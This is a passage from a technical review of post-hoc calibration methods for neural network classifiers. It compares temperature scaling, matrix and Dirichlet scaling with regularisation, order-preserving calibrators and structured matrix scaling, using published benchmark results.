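| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% | 2.66% |
| ResNet-50, Birds | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% | 4.34% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | no result | 4.36% |
| Averaging network, 20 News | 8.02% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.10% | 3.60% |

Temperature and matrix scaling performed similarly with ten classes, but with a hundred, matrix scaling left the ResNet worse calibrated than before. It also raised the network's error rate from 27.8% to 38.8% and its log loss from 1.50 to 2.56, while temperature scaling lowered the log loss to 1.04. On ImageNet, where matrix scaling has about a million parameters, the fit did not converge.

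The fitted temperature has to match only one average from the calibration set, the average logit of the true class. Guo and colleagues proved that temperature scaling gives the highest-entropy probabilities that match this average, so in that sense it uses nothing else from the data. Matrix scaling has to match one such average for every pair of a logit and a class, plus one per class for the offsets, which makes 10,100 averages on CIFAR-100. Each concerns a class with only about 50 calibration images, and the fit reproduces whatever is peculiar to those images.

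Guo and colleagues put the failure down to the number of classes, since the number of parameters grows with its square. But the size of the calibration set matters as much. The next table divides the number of calibration examples by the number of parameters in matrix scaling and compares the result with the difference in log loss that they measured:

| Data | Classes | Examples per parameter | Log loss of matrix scaling minus that of temperature scaling |
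|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 0.07 | +1.45 |
| Cars | 196 | 0.1 | +0.49 |
| CIFAR-100 (five networks) | 100 | 0.5 | +0.48 to +1.52 |
| 20 News (news articles) | 20 | 5 | +0.17 |
| Reuters (news articles) | 8 | 15 | +0.05 |
| Film reviews, five grades | 5 | 37 | −0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 (five networks) | 10 | 45 | −0.005 to +0.005 |
| SVHN | 10 | 55 | +0.010 |

The harm is already clear on Reuters, which has only eight classes, and it mostly disappears once there are about 40 examples per parameter. SVHN departs slightly from this pattern. Its network misclassifies only 2% of images, so 6,000 calibration images probably include little more than a hundred mistakes to learn from.

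### Was the miscalibration really so simple?

Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of neural networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". Their main evidence was that the multipliers fitted by vector scaling were nearly equal, which made it in effect the same as temperature scaling. They also pointed out that histogram binning usually beat isotonic regression and BBQ, which are more general.

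Overconfidence seems to have been the main problem, and it probably came from training. Guo and colleagues varied the depth and width of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found that ECE grew with both, and also when they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. They did not claim to have shown causes. The uncalibrated ECE on CIFAR-100 was 4.9% for the old LeNet and 10% to 17% for the four deeper networks. If a network is overconfident in all its predictions, a single temperature will correct most of the miscalibration.

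"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) states that temperature scaling outperformed every other method on the image tasks, but it had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) for only 10 of the 15 image networks. Histogram binning did best on the car images and SVHN, BBQ on one CIFAR-10 network, and vector scaling on two CIFAR-100 networks. Temperature scaling did not have the lowest ECE on any of the four text classifiers. Matrix scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling only once, when classifying film reviews into five grades (2.39% against 2.56%).

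Vector scaling did better on log loss, where it and temperature scaling each had the lowest value for eight of the 19 networks. Matrix scaling had the lowest for two, and the last network was a tie. Isotonic regression had a lower log loss than histogram binning, the simplest binning method, for 17 of the 19. Histogram binning also changed many predictions. For one ImageNet network, it lowered ECE from 6.3% to 4.5% but raised the error rate from 22.6% to 48.3%.

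For all but one of the networks, temperature and vector scaling differed by less than 0.01 in log loss. Each score comes from a single split of the data, so many of these wins could easily go the other way on another split. The small differences also do not show that there was nothing more to correct. With 5,000 examples and 100 classes, fitting the parameters of vector scaling should add about 0.02 to the log loss, by the $p/(2n)$ rule. On CIFAR-100, vector scaling was only about 0.005 worse than temperature scaling on average, so it may have gained about 0.015 by correcting real differences between classes, then lost that gain to noise. Similarly, fitting matrix scaling on CIFAR-10 should have raised the log loss by 0.01, but it matched temperature scaling. This inference assumes that the optimization converged, which it may not have. Stopping early leaves the parameters near their starting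 values, which limits overfitting much as a penalty would.

Guo and colleagues published no scores for a penalised matrix scaling, so their claim that regularisation would not prevent overfitting was a prediction.

### What temperature scaling missed

Two years later, Kull and colleagues objected to the measure as well as the prediction. Their example was a 32-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. According to their slides, the uncorrected network is right on only 58% of the images it labels with 90% confidence. After temperature scaling, it is right on 88% of the images it labels with that confidence, and top-class ECE, the usual measure, falls from 4.5% to 0.8%.

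Kull and colleagues then looked at one class at a time. When the temperature-scaled network gave a photograph a 90% probability of belonging to class 2, it was right only 76% of the time. For class 4, the network was underconfident. These errors largely cancel when all the classes are pooled, and no single temperature can correct both. After the more complex correction that Kull and colleagues proposed, 90% of the photographs given a 90% probability of belonging to class 2 did belong to it.

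They also ran a significance test that Vaicenavicius and colleagues had devised. The test draws random labels from the classifier's own probabilities 10,000 times and counts how often they give a larger ECE than the real labels. For top-class calibration after temperature scaling, this happened 170 times, a p-value of 0.017. For class-wise calibration, the p-value was below 0.0001 after temperature scaling and 0.016 after the richer correction. The richer correction came much closer to passing, but both fail at the common 5% threshold.

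The gap at 90% is also a good deal more dramatic than the average. Few photographs get probabilities in that range, and averaged over all test images the error for class 2 was 1.0 percentage point with temperature scaling and 0.3 with the alternative. Added up over the ten classes, as the published scores appear to be, class-wise ECE fell from 0.048 to 0.029. (The main text of Kull and colleagues gives 0.186 and 0.180 for this network, but those figures match the same design trained on CIFAR-100.)

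### Dirichlet calibration

The richer correction is Dirichlet calibration. It takes the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities $p$, applies a full linear map, and puts the result through the softmax:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(W \ln p + b)$$

Dirichlet calibration is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one. Suppose that within each class $i$ the classifier's outputs follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_{i1}, \ldots, \alpha_{iK}$. Its density is proportional to the product of $p_j^{\alpha_{ij}-1}$ over all $j$, so the log density is linear in $\ln p$. Bayes' theorem then gives the formula above, with $w_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} - 1$ and an offset that depends on how common the class is. Kull and colleagues stress that the calibrator can be useful even when the outputs do not follow this distribution, just as Platt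 scaling can be useful when the scores are not normal.

Like matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration has $K(K+1)$ parameters and includes temperature scaling as a special case. The only difference is that Dirichlet calibration takes log probabilities as input instead of logits. Logits of (4, 2, 1) and (14, 12, 11) produce the same probabilities, so Dirichlet calibration must give the same output for both, whereas matrix scaling can give different ones. But Dirichlet calibration also works on classifiers that have no logits, such as decision trees, as long as any probability of zero is replaced with a tiny positive number before taking the logarithm.

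An off-diagonal weight sets how the probability of one class responds to that of another. In an example from Kull and colleagues, the map fitted to a network trained on SVHN raises the probability of class 2 whenever class 8 has a high probability. After calibration, the network mistook class 2 for class 8 in 26 fewer images and class 8 for class 2 in 17 more. Over all ten classes, out of about 21,000 images, calibration corrected 101 more predictions than it made wrong. This lowered the error rate from 3.83% to 3.35%, which temperature scaling cannot do because it never changes the predicted class.

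### The penalty and how they tuned it

To stop so many parameters from overfitting, Kull and colleagues added two terms to the log loss. They called the scheme off-diagonal and intercept regularisation (ODIR):

$$\text{log loss} \;+\; \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}^2 \;+\; \mu \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_j b_j^2$$

The diagonal weights carry no penalty, so each class can keep its own multiplier. As $\lambda$ and $\mu$ grow, the calibrator approaches vector scaling without offsets, which still has $K$ free parameters. An ordinary L2 penalty applies equally to every weight, so a strong one also pulls the diagonal towards zero, which makes all classes equally probable.

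Kull and colleagues chose $\lambda$ and $\mu$ by five-fold cross-validation inside the calibration set. They kept the five calibrators fitted with the best pair, each fitted on four fifths of the examples, and averaged their predictions. The averaging gives a small advantage, because the log loss of averaged probabilities is never higher than the average of the separate log losses. Temperature and vector scaling have nothing to tune and apparently got a single fit each, so comparing them with the penalised methods does not isolate the effect of the number of parameters.

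### Eleven older classifiers on 21 small data sets

In the larger of their two experiments, Kull and colleagues trained 11 standard classifiers, none of them deep networks, on each of 21 public data sets. The classifiers included naive Bayes, decision trees, support vector machines and a small neural network, and the data sets had 150 to 101,500 examples and 3 to 15 classes. Of the 231 combinations, 229 finished. Kull and colleagues compared eight calibrators and the uncorrected output by nested cross-validation and ranked the nine from best to worst each time.

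On log loss, Dirichlet calibration had an average rank of 2.7 with an L2 penalty and 3.5 with ODIR. Vector scaling averaged 4.4, one-versus-rest histogram binning with equal-width bins 5.1, and temperature scaling 5.7. Temperature scaling ranked ahead of Dirichlet calibration with the L2 penalty only for random forests.

Ranks don't show the size of the differences, some of which were very large. In the supplement of Kull and colleagues, naive Bayes on a four-class data set of 1,728 cars has a log loss of 1.57 without correction, 0.92 after temperature scaling and 0.38 after Dirichlet calibration. Naive Bayes treats related features as independent evidence, which can distort its probabilities differently for each class. Cross-validation mostly selected weak penalties, since there was little need for regularization with so few classes. The most common L2 strength was 0.001, and cross-validation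 often selected the smallest available value, 0.0000001.

This experiment shows that the argument for a single temperature does not apply to classifiers in general. It is weaker evidence about large networks, whose outputs have a different kind of error and often cover many more classes.

### Fourteen deep networks

For the networks, Kull and colleagues followed the set-up of 2017 closely. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, trained 11 networks, added 3 pretrained ones, and fitted the calibrators on 5,000 images (6,000 for the SVHN network they trained themselves). They left out unpenalised matrix scaling because Guo and colleagues had already shown how badly it did. The scores for the 110-layer ResNets are typical:

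| ResNet-110 | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Vector | Dirichlet with ODIR | Matrix with ODIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, log loss | 0.358 | 0.209 | 0.206 | 0.205 | 0.204 |
| CIFAR-100, log loss | 1.694 | 1.092 | 1.089 | 1.096 | 1.074 |
| CIFAR-100, top-class ECE | 18.5% | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100, error rate | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.4% | 28.4% | 28.5% |

Matrix scaling did not fail as it had in 2017. With 10,100 parameters and a tuned penalty, it left the error rate unchanged and had the lowest log loss of the five methods. It had lower log loss than temperature scaling on 11 of the 14 networks, including 5 of the 6 CIFAR-100 networks, and it lowered the error rate on 10. The prediction that regularisation could not make a calibrator of this size work was wrong, at least for these networks and with this tuning.

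The kind of penalty mattered a great deal. Dirichlet calibration with the L2 penalty did well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it left the ResNet with a top-class ECE of 14.5% and a log loss of 1.21, much worse than temperature scaling. The CIFAR-100 results with that penalty alone would have supported Guo and colleagues' conclusion.

Dirichlet calibration, as opposed to matrix scaling with the same ODIR penalty, was not very successful on CIFAR-100. It had a higher log loss than temperature scaling on 5 of the 6 networks, though a lower class-wise ECE on 5 of 6. Kull and colleagues attribute the difference between Dirichlet calibration and matrix scaling to information lost in converting logits to probabilities. They also found that on many networks the fitted Dirichlet map was very close to temperature scaling, which is roughly what Guo and colleagues had said.

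On top-class ECE, the measure used in 2017, temperature scaling was still the best method for 5 of the 6 CIFAR-100 networks. For the wide ResNet, its ECE was 1.5%, against 2.6% for penalised matrix scaling, though matrix scaling had the lower log loss. Which study to believe therefore depends partly on the measure, and ECE itself has weaknesses.

The gains were also small. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ResNet's log loss by 0.60, and penalised matrix scaling lowered it by a further 0.02. The LeNets, which classify poorly to begin with, were the clear exceptions. On CIFAR-100, the LeNet's log loss was 2.65 after temperature scaling and 2.49 after penalised matrix scaling, which also reduced its error rate from 66.4% to 62.4%.

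### Did the off-diagonal weights do anything?

A reviewer of Kull and colleagues' paper suspected that the penalty was strong enough to push all the off-diagonal weights to zero. Penalised matrix scaling would then be equivalent to vector scaling, and its good scores would not be evidence about fitting 10,100 parameters. In their summary of the reviews, the organisers of NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, called the results "mixed" and the differences "rather small", and asked for an analysis of this point.

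Kull and colleagues set the off-diagonal weights of each fitted matrix to zero and measured the log loss again. It barely changed for 6 of the 14 networks, so the suspicion was right for those, but it got worse for the other 8. This test exaggerates the value of the off-diagonal weights, because the diagonal weights had been fitted to work together with them. Comparing penalised matrix scaling with vector scaling fitted on its own is fairer, and gives a gain of about 0.015 in log loss for the CIFAR-100 ResNet.

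That gain is small but seems to be real. Kull and colleagues retrained seven of the eight networks on two more splits of the data and reported that matrix scaling won every time. In their supplement, it won 13 of the 14 reruns and lost the other, for a LeNet on CIFAR-10, by 0.0002. In their published reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they put the median improvement over vector scaling at 0.8% in log loss and 0.5% in error rate. One reviewer still doubted that this was worth the switch, which seems reasonable for most uses of an image classifier. Vector scaling also had the better average rank on class-wise ECE.

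Neither study varied the size of the calibration set for a given task, and Kull and colleagues tested no network with more than 100 classes. The success of their method also depended on choosing $\lambda$ and $\mu$ separately for each network. The formula divides $\lambda$ by the number of off-diagonal weights, which is 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred. The same $\lambda$ therefore penalizes each weight 110 times less with a hundred classes, where overfitting is the greater danger. *Classifier Calibration*, a 2021 survey, warns that Dirichlet calibration can overfit on small data sets, and Berta and colleagues later found that its penalty failed on CIFAR-100 with the logits that Kull and colleagues had published.

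## Flexible calibrators that keep the predicted class

In 2017, matrix scaling did the most harm by changing predictions, raising a ResNet's error rate on CIFAR-100 by 11 percentage points. Temperature scaling cannot do this because it never changes the predicted class. Since 2020, researchers have built calibrators that also keep the predicted class but can correct the probabilities in more ways than temperature scaling. The simplest have three free parameters, and others are small neural networks.

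### How a linear calibrator changes the winner

In the earlier example of cats, dogs and foxes, a high dog logit was also partial evidence for a cat. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph logits of 3.0 for cat, 2.8 for dog and 3.2 for fox. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40, so the prediction is fox. The correct matrix adds half the dog logit to the cat score and half the cat logit to the dog score. The scores become 1.9, 1.8 and 1.2, which give probabilities of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, so the prediction changes to cat.

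The change improves the prediction here because the weights are the true ones. If dog logits carried no information about cats and a noisy fit had produced the same weights by chance, the calibrator would have replaced a better guess with a worse one. The loss may not show this damage. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which is about classifiers that label every pixel of an image, warns that a calibrator can lower the calibration loss while reordering the classes, so that the predicted map overlaps less with the true regions.

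### Why only a temperature is safe among linear maps

Mattei and Loureiro asked which weights $W$ and offsets $b$ leave the top class unchanged for every possible list of logits. They proved that these must have the form

$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^\top, \qquad b = \gamma \mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, $\alpha$ is any list of $K$ numbers and $\gamma$ is any number. The corrected score of class $k$ is then $\beta z_k$ plus $\alpha^\top z + \gamma$, which is the same for every class. The softmax cancels the common part, and what remains is temperature scaling with $T = 1/\beta$. The same holds for Dirichlet calibration.

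The proof uses ties. If all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place, and the map has to keep the tie, so all the offsets are equal. If cat and fox have a logit of 1 and every other class has 0, cat and fox must still tie after the correction. If the dog logit is then raised to 1 as well, all three must tie. Raising it changes the cat and fox scores only by the weight each puts on the dog logit, so those two weights are equal. The same argument works for any three classes, so all the off-diagonal weights in a column are the same. A tie among all $K$ classes then shows that each diagonal weight exceeds the off-diagonal weight in its column by the same amount $\beta$, which is positive because a class whose logit alone is raised has to win. (Two classes need a separate, shorter argument.) In the cat–dog–fox matrix, the dog logit has a weight of one half for cat and zero for fox,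 so the predicted class had to change for some photographs.

The theorem covers every possible list of logits, but a test set contains only some of them. A matrix close to a multiple of the identity changes the predicted class only when the top two classes are nearly tied, which may be the case for very few images.

Mattei and Loureiro advise engineers to prefer temperature scaling to matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration when the classifier is very accurate. If it is right 98% of the time, changing its predicted classes can add at most 2 points of accuracy and can remove far more. Weaker classifiers have more to gain, and some LeNets gained accuracy from matrix scaling in 2019. Rahimi, Shaban and colleagues (2020) found in *Intra Order-Preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* that penalised matrix scaling raised accuracy on 8 of 14 networks, by at most 0.4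 points, and lowered it on 5, by up to 1.1. Four of those five networks classified cars or birds, the tasks where matrix scaling had the fewest examples per parameter in 2017.

Mattei and Loureiro also take the theorem as an argument for nonlinear calibrators, since only these can preserve the predicted class while doing more than temperature scaling. Most of these calibrators preserve the entire ranking of the classes. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) uses "accuracy-preserving" and "order-preserving" interchangeably, but preserving the order is the stronger condition because it also preserves the classifier's top five classes.

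### Mixing three sets of probabilities

Ensemble temperature scaling, from Zhang, Kailkhura and Han (2020), in *Mix-n-Match*, is the smallest step beyond a single temperature. It averages the temperature-scaled probabilities, the original ones and a uniform distribution:

$$\hat p = w_1\,\text{softmax}(z/T) + w_2\,\text{softmax}(z) + w_3\,\tfrac{1}{K}$$

The weights on the temperature-scaled, original and uniform probabilities are nonnegative and sum to one, so there are three free parameters, the temperature and two of the weights. For logits of (4, 2, 1), a temperature of 2 and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.66, 0.21 and 0.13. The classes keep their order because the temperature-scaled and original probabilities rank them identically and the uniform part adds the same amount to each. The uniform part also limits the log loss of a confident mistake, because it gives every class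 a minimum probability. With a uniform weight of 0.05 and ten classes, that minimum is 0.005.

Three parameters can hardly overfit, since by the $p/(2n)$ rule they add about 0.0003 to the log loss with 5,000 examples. The benefit over temperature scaling varies widely between experiments. Tomani, Cremers and Buettner (2021), in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, tested five ImageNet networks and found an average top-class ECE of 3.3% with temperature scaling and 1.6% with the mix. But *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* reports 2.8% for both methods on an ImageNet ResNet-152.

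Zhang and colleagues also adapted isotonic regression. Their version fits one strictly increasing curve for all the classes together instead of a separate curve for each, so it cannot reorder the probabilities. On Tomani and colleagues' ImageNet networks, its calibration error averaged 3.4%, no better than temperature scaling.

### Rescaling the gaps between ranked logits

Rahimi and colleagues characterised every continuous map that keeps the order of the logits and built a neural network to learn one. It works in four steps:

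1. Sort the logits from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply each gap between neighbours by a positive number that a small network computes from the logits.
3. Add the new gaps back up, starting from the lowest class.
4. Return the results to the original class order.

The sorted logits (4, 2, 1) have gaps of 2 and 1. If the network's multipliers are 0.5 and 1.2, the new gaps are 1 and 1.2, and the new logits are (2.2, 1.2, 0). The top class's probability falls from 0.84 to 0.68. Positive gaps stay positive, so the classes keep their order. If the multipliers are all the same constant, the method reduces to temperature scaling.

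Rahimi and colleagues limited overfitting with a penalty on the network's weights and with two restrictions on the map. The order-invariant version feeds the network the sorted logits, so it learns one correction for all classes. The diagonal version is narrower still: one increasing function, applied separately to each logit. They chose the penalty strength and the size of the network by cross-validation. These are the top-class ECEs for four of their 14 networks, with an ordinary neural network, tuned the same way but free to reorder the classes, in the last column:

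| Network and data | Temperature | Matrix with ODIR | General order-preserving | Order-invariant | Diagonal | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.13% | 1.06% | 1.19% | 0.61% | 0.67% | 1.70% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 2.38% | 2.74% | 2.53% | 1.19% | 5.07% | 3.46% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2.08% | 5.67% | 1.67% | 1.09% | 0.87% | 12.97% |
| PNASNet5, ImageNet | 7.13% | 2.17% | 1.33% | 0.84% | 1.17% | 3.16% |

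The unrestricted network lowered the ImageNet ResNet's accuracy by 33 points and doubled its ECE from the uncalibrated 6.5%, even with a tuned penalty. Preserving the order of the class scores prevented that collapse but did not reliably beat temperature scaling. The general order-preserving version had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on only 6 of the 14 networks, compared with 10 for the order-invariant version and 11 for the diagonal one, so the extra restrictions accounted for much of the improvement.

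The diagonal version cannot change the predicted class, but it can still fit the wrong confidence. It also did badly on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where its ECE was twice that of temperature scaling. Tomani and colleagues, who ran it without tuning, got an ECE of 9.3% on a CIFAR-100 network where temperature scaling gave 3.6%, and on one ImageNet network it did not converge to a useful solution.

Averaged over all 14 networks, the diagonal version reduced ECE to 27% of its original value, and temperature scaling reduced it to 42%. Log loss fell much less, to 74.9% of its original value with the diagonal version and 76.6% with temperature scaling.

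### A temperature for each prediction

Parameterised temperature scaling, which Tomani and colleagues proposed, still divides all of an input's logits by a single temperature, but the temperature varies between inputs. A network with two hidden layers of five nodes each computes it from the input's ten highest logits, in sorted order. As long as the temperature is positive, the order of the classes cannot change.

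The network has 91 weights and offsets, regardless of the number of classes. Tomani and colleagues fitted them by minimising the Brier score, with the same settings for every classifier, so they had no penalty strength to tune. They relied on the network's small size to prevent overfitting. With the 12,500 calibration images they used for ImageNet, the 91 parameters should add roughly 0.004 to the log loss, if the classical rule holds for this kind of network.

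| ImageNet network | Uncalibrated | Temperature | Three-part mix | Temperature per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.26% | 1.85% | 1.35% | 1.34% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.39% | 2.17% | 1.02% | 0.97% |
| DenseNet-169 | 6.13% | 1.97% | 1.08% | 1.05% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.98% | 5.91% | 2.94% | 1.43% |

By their own figures, Tomani and colleagues' method had the lowest ECE on seven of nine networks, with near ties on the other two, though they say it was lowest everywhere. Its average improvement of 30% over the three-part mix comes mostly from a few networks. On the first three networks in the table, its 91 parameters did hardly better than the mix's three. The gain is clearer on MobileNetV2, where using a single temperature doubled the uncalibrated ECE.

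Removing the nonlinear steps from the network makes the temperature a weighted sum of the ten logits plus an offset. This raised the average ECE on ImageNet only from 1.28% to 1.36%, compared with 3.3% for one fixed temperature, so 11 effective parameters were enough for most of the gain. With a tenth of the calibration images, however, the full network did worse than plain temperature scaling. Other methods compute the temperature from the classifier's internal features, so they need access to more than its outputs.

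### Calibrating only the answer to "is it right?"

*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) presents top-versus-all, a method that reduces calibration for any number of classes to the yes/no question of whether the prediction is correct. For each calibration example, the engineer records the predicted class's probability and whether the prediction was right, then fits any two-class calibrator to those pairs. The calibrator changes only the confidence, so the predicted class stays the same.

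Top-versus-all fits its calibrator on much more balanced data than one-versus-rest does. On ImageNet, a calibration set of 25,000 images has only 25 positive examples for each one-versus-rest calibrator. If the classifier is 80% accurate, the single top-versus-all calibrator has 20,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples.

Scaling methods benefit in another way, because the yes/no version of log loss directly penalises confidence in a wrong prediction. Ordinary log loss rewards a higher probability for the true class, which lowers that confidence only as a side effect. For vector scaling, the paper adds a penalty of 0.01 times the average squared distance of the multipliers from 1. Vector scaling fitted this way can still change the predicted class.

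| Top-class ECE | Temperature | Temperature, top-versus-all | Vector | Vector, top-versus-all with penalty | Histogram binning, one-versus-rest | Histogram binning, top-versus-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, convolutional networks | 4.65% | 2.96% | 4.91% | 2.35% | 9.56% | 1.02% |
| ImageNet, ResNets | 2.65% | 1.89% | 2.77% | 1.67% | 7.49% | 0.55% |
| ImageNet-21K (10,450 classes), MobileNetV3 | 8.69% | 4.39% | 2.52% | 2.40% | 5.50% | 0.17% |
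| DynaSent (3 classes of text), RoBERTa | 12.07% | 12.07% | 14.66% | 6.80% | 1.05% | 0.91% |

Histogram binning was one of the weaker methods in 2017 on image data with many classes, but it was the best in the comparison. On DynaSent, a temperature was clearly the wrong form of correction. It reduced the error only from 16% to 12%, and changing the loss made no difference.

The drawback is that these methods calibrate only the top class. Histogram binning also gives different outputs the same confidence, so the paper recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression when users need to rank predictions by confidence. ECE also favors histogram binning, since both average within bins. The Brier score improved for most of the calibrators, but not for isotonic regression, which had the best score.

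### Nonlinear designs of 2025 and 2026

*Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* assigns the multipliers and offsets of vector scaling to ranks instead of classes. The highest logit always gets one multiplier and offset, the second highest gets another pair, and so on, under constraints that keep the logits in order. The method has $2K$ parameters, as vector scaling does, and sorting the logits is the nonlinear step that the theorem requires.

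The invertible logits transformation (InvLT) of August 2026 returns to the diagonal idea of one function for every logit. Rahimi and colleagues had guaranteed an increasing function by numerically integrating a positive one, which is slow. InvLT uses an ordinary small network and trains a second network to undo it. A continuous function that can be undone must either always rise or always fall, and a falling one would reverse the ranking and have a terrible loss. The paper compares the designs on the same ResNets, with 5,000 calibration images each:

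| Calibrator | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 log loss | ImageNet ECE | ImageNet log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.88% | 0.98 | 12.83% | 0.87 |
| Temperature | 4.67% | 0.91 | 2.77% | 0.75 |
| Three-part mix | 2.72% | 0.90 | 2.79% | 0.75 |
| Temperature per prediction | 2.59% | 0.89 | 2.66% | 0.74 |
| Diagonal | 2.48% | 0.79 | 0.56% | 0.67 |
| InvLT | 1.67% | 0.79 | 0.39% | 0.67 |

The two methods that apply a curved function to the logits lowered log loss by 0.08 to 0.12 compared with a single temperature, while those that only vary or mix temperatures lowered it by at most 0.02. A temperature, even one computed for each input, scales every gap between logits by the same factor. A curved function can widen the gap between the leading classes and shrink the gaps among the unlikely ones. This affects log loss, which depends on the probability given to the true class even when the model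 predicts another class.

These gains are far larger than the 2020 average for the diagonal method and may not carry over to other networks. The ImageNet ResNet-152 here has an uncalibrated ECE of 12.8%, twice that of the ResNet-152 that Rahimi and colleagues used, so it was evidently trained differently and had more miscalibration to correct.

InvLT's penalty checks the function at a finite number of points, which does not guarantee that the function always increases. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, Zhan and Shen (2026), two of InvLT's three inventors, fitted it ten times on 25,000 ImageNet images. Four of the fitted functions decreased over a range that contained 32% to 55% of the test logits. Accuracy and calibration error did not reveal the problem, presumably because those logits belonged to classes that had no chance of being predicted.

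Their replacement guarantees the order. It maps each logit $u$ to

$$\alpha\,\bigl(u + h(u; v)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive scale, $v$ holds the input's two highest probabilities and $h$ is a small network. After every training step, they shrink the weights of $h$ where necessary so that its slope in $u$ never exceeds a limit $L$ below 1. With $L = 0.5$, the slope of the whole map stays between $0.5\alpha$ and $1.5\alpha$, so it always rises, whatever the data. The bound also limits how far overfitting can go, since the correction can depart from a fixed temperature only by those factors. Because $v$ differs between inputs, so does the curve.

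Zhan and Shen justify the dependence on $v$ with CIFAR-100 images whose top logit lies between 10 and 11. The uncalibrated network was overconfident by 18 points on the half whose second-highest logit was closer to the top one, and by 4 points on the other half. A single temperature already lowers confidence by different amounts depending on the gap between the top two logits, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. With two classes, for example, $T = 2$ lowers a confidence of 0.80 by 13 points and one of 0.99 by 8.

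Their calibrator had the lowest ECE and log loss of 13 methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it tied with InvLT on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 its ECE was 1.89%, and the best competitor's was 3.43%. InvLT was one of the competitors, so its ECE in this November comparison was at least 3.43%, although its August paper reported 1.67% on the same type of network. Evidently, a lead of one or two percentage points of ECE among these methods can disappear when the same research group repeats the comparison.

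## Experiments with regularisation matched to the size of the calibration set

The accuracy-preserving calibrators avoid the failure of matrix scaling by dropping its matrix. Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues published at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, keeps the matrix but fits it with a penalty that depends on the numbers of classes and calibration examples. The method stays close to temperature scaling when there are few examples and approaches unpenalised matrix scaling when there are many.

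### How structured matrix scaling works

The fit has four steps:

1. Fit a single temperature, and mix the resulting probabilities with the uniform distribution, giving them weights of $n/(n+1)$ and $1/(n+1)$.
2. Take the logarithms of these probabilities, $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_K$.
3. Give each class $i$ a new score, and apply the softmax to the scores:
$$(1 + v_i)\,\ell_i + \sum_{j \neq i} m_{ij}\,\ell_j + b_i$$
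4. Choose the diagonal terms $v$, the off-diagonal terms $m$ and the offsets $b$ that minimise
$$\text{log loss} + \frac{K}{n}\sum_i v_i^2 + \frac{K}{n}\sum_i b_i^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\sum_{i \neq j} m_{ij}^2$$

If every $v$, $m$ and $b$ is zero, the output is the same as in step 1. Structured vector scaling is the same method without the off-diagonal terms.

The mixing in step 1 protects against the case where the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set and the best temperature would therefore be zero. With 5,000 examples and ten classes, step 1 gives every class a probability of at least 0.00002, so a confident mistake then has a log loss of at most 10.8.

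The initial temperature also puts all classifiers on a common scale. If one classifier's logits are ten times as large as another's, weight changes a tenth as large have the same effect on its probabilities, but the quadratic penalty on them is a hundredth as large. Without the initial temperature, the same penalty would constrain an overconfident classifier less than an unconfident one.

### What the penalty assumes about the weights

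Each regularisation coefficient is the number of parameters in the group divided by $n$, the number of calibration examples. For ten classes, the off-diagonal coefficient is 0.18 with 500 examples and 0.0018 with 50,000. With 500 examples, moving one off-diagonal weight from 0 to 0.1 is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the average log loss on the calibration set by more than 0.0018. With 50,000 examples, the threshold is 0.000018.

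A quadratic penalty is equivalent to assuming in advance that the weights are normally distributed around their defaults. Here the assumed standard deviation of an off-diagonal weight is $1/\sqrt{2K(K-1)}$, whatever the size of the calibration set. The expected sum of the squared off-diagonal weights is then one half, so the total freedom of the matrix does not grow with the number of classes. For the diagonal terms and for the offsets, the expected sum of squared deviations from the defaults is also one half each.

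The penalty of Dirichlet calibration works the other way, since each weight becomes freer as the number of classes grows. With the default Dirichlet strength of 0.001, the two penalties compare as follows for a calibration set of 5,000 examples:

| | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling, coefficient per squared weight | 0.018 | 1.98 |
| Dirichlet default, coefficient per squared weight | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |
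| Structured matrix scaling, assumed typical weight | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Dirichlet default, assumed typical weight | 3 | 31 |

At a hundred classes the coefficients differ by a factor of about 20 million. An unchanged class has a diagonal weight of 1, so a penalty under which off-diagonal weights of 31 are ordinary hardly restrains the fit. The 2019 coefficient also does not shrink as $n$ grows, so at a fixed strength the assumption about the weights becomes stricter with more data, when it is needed less. Kull and colleagues avoided both problems by choosing the strength separately for each network.

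### How they chose the constants

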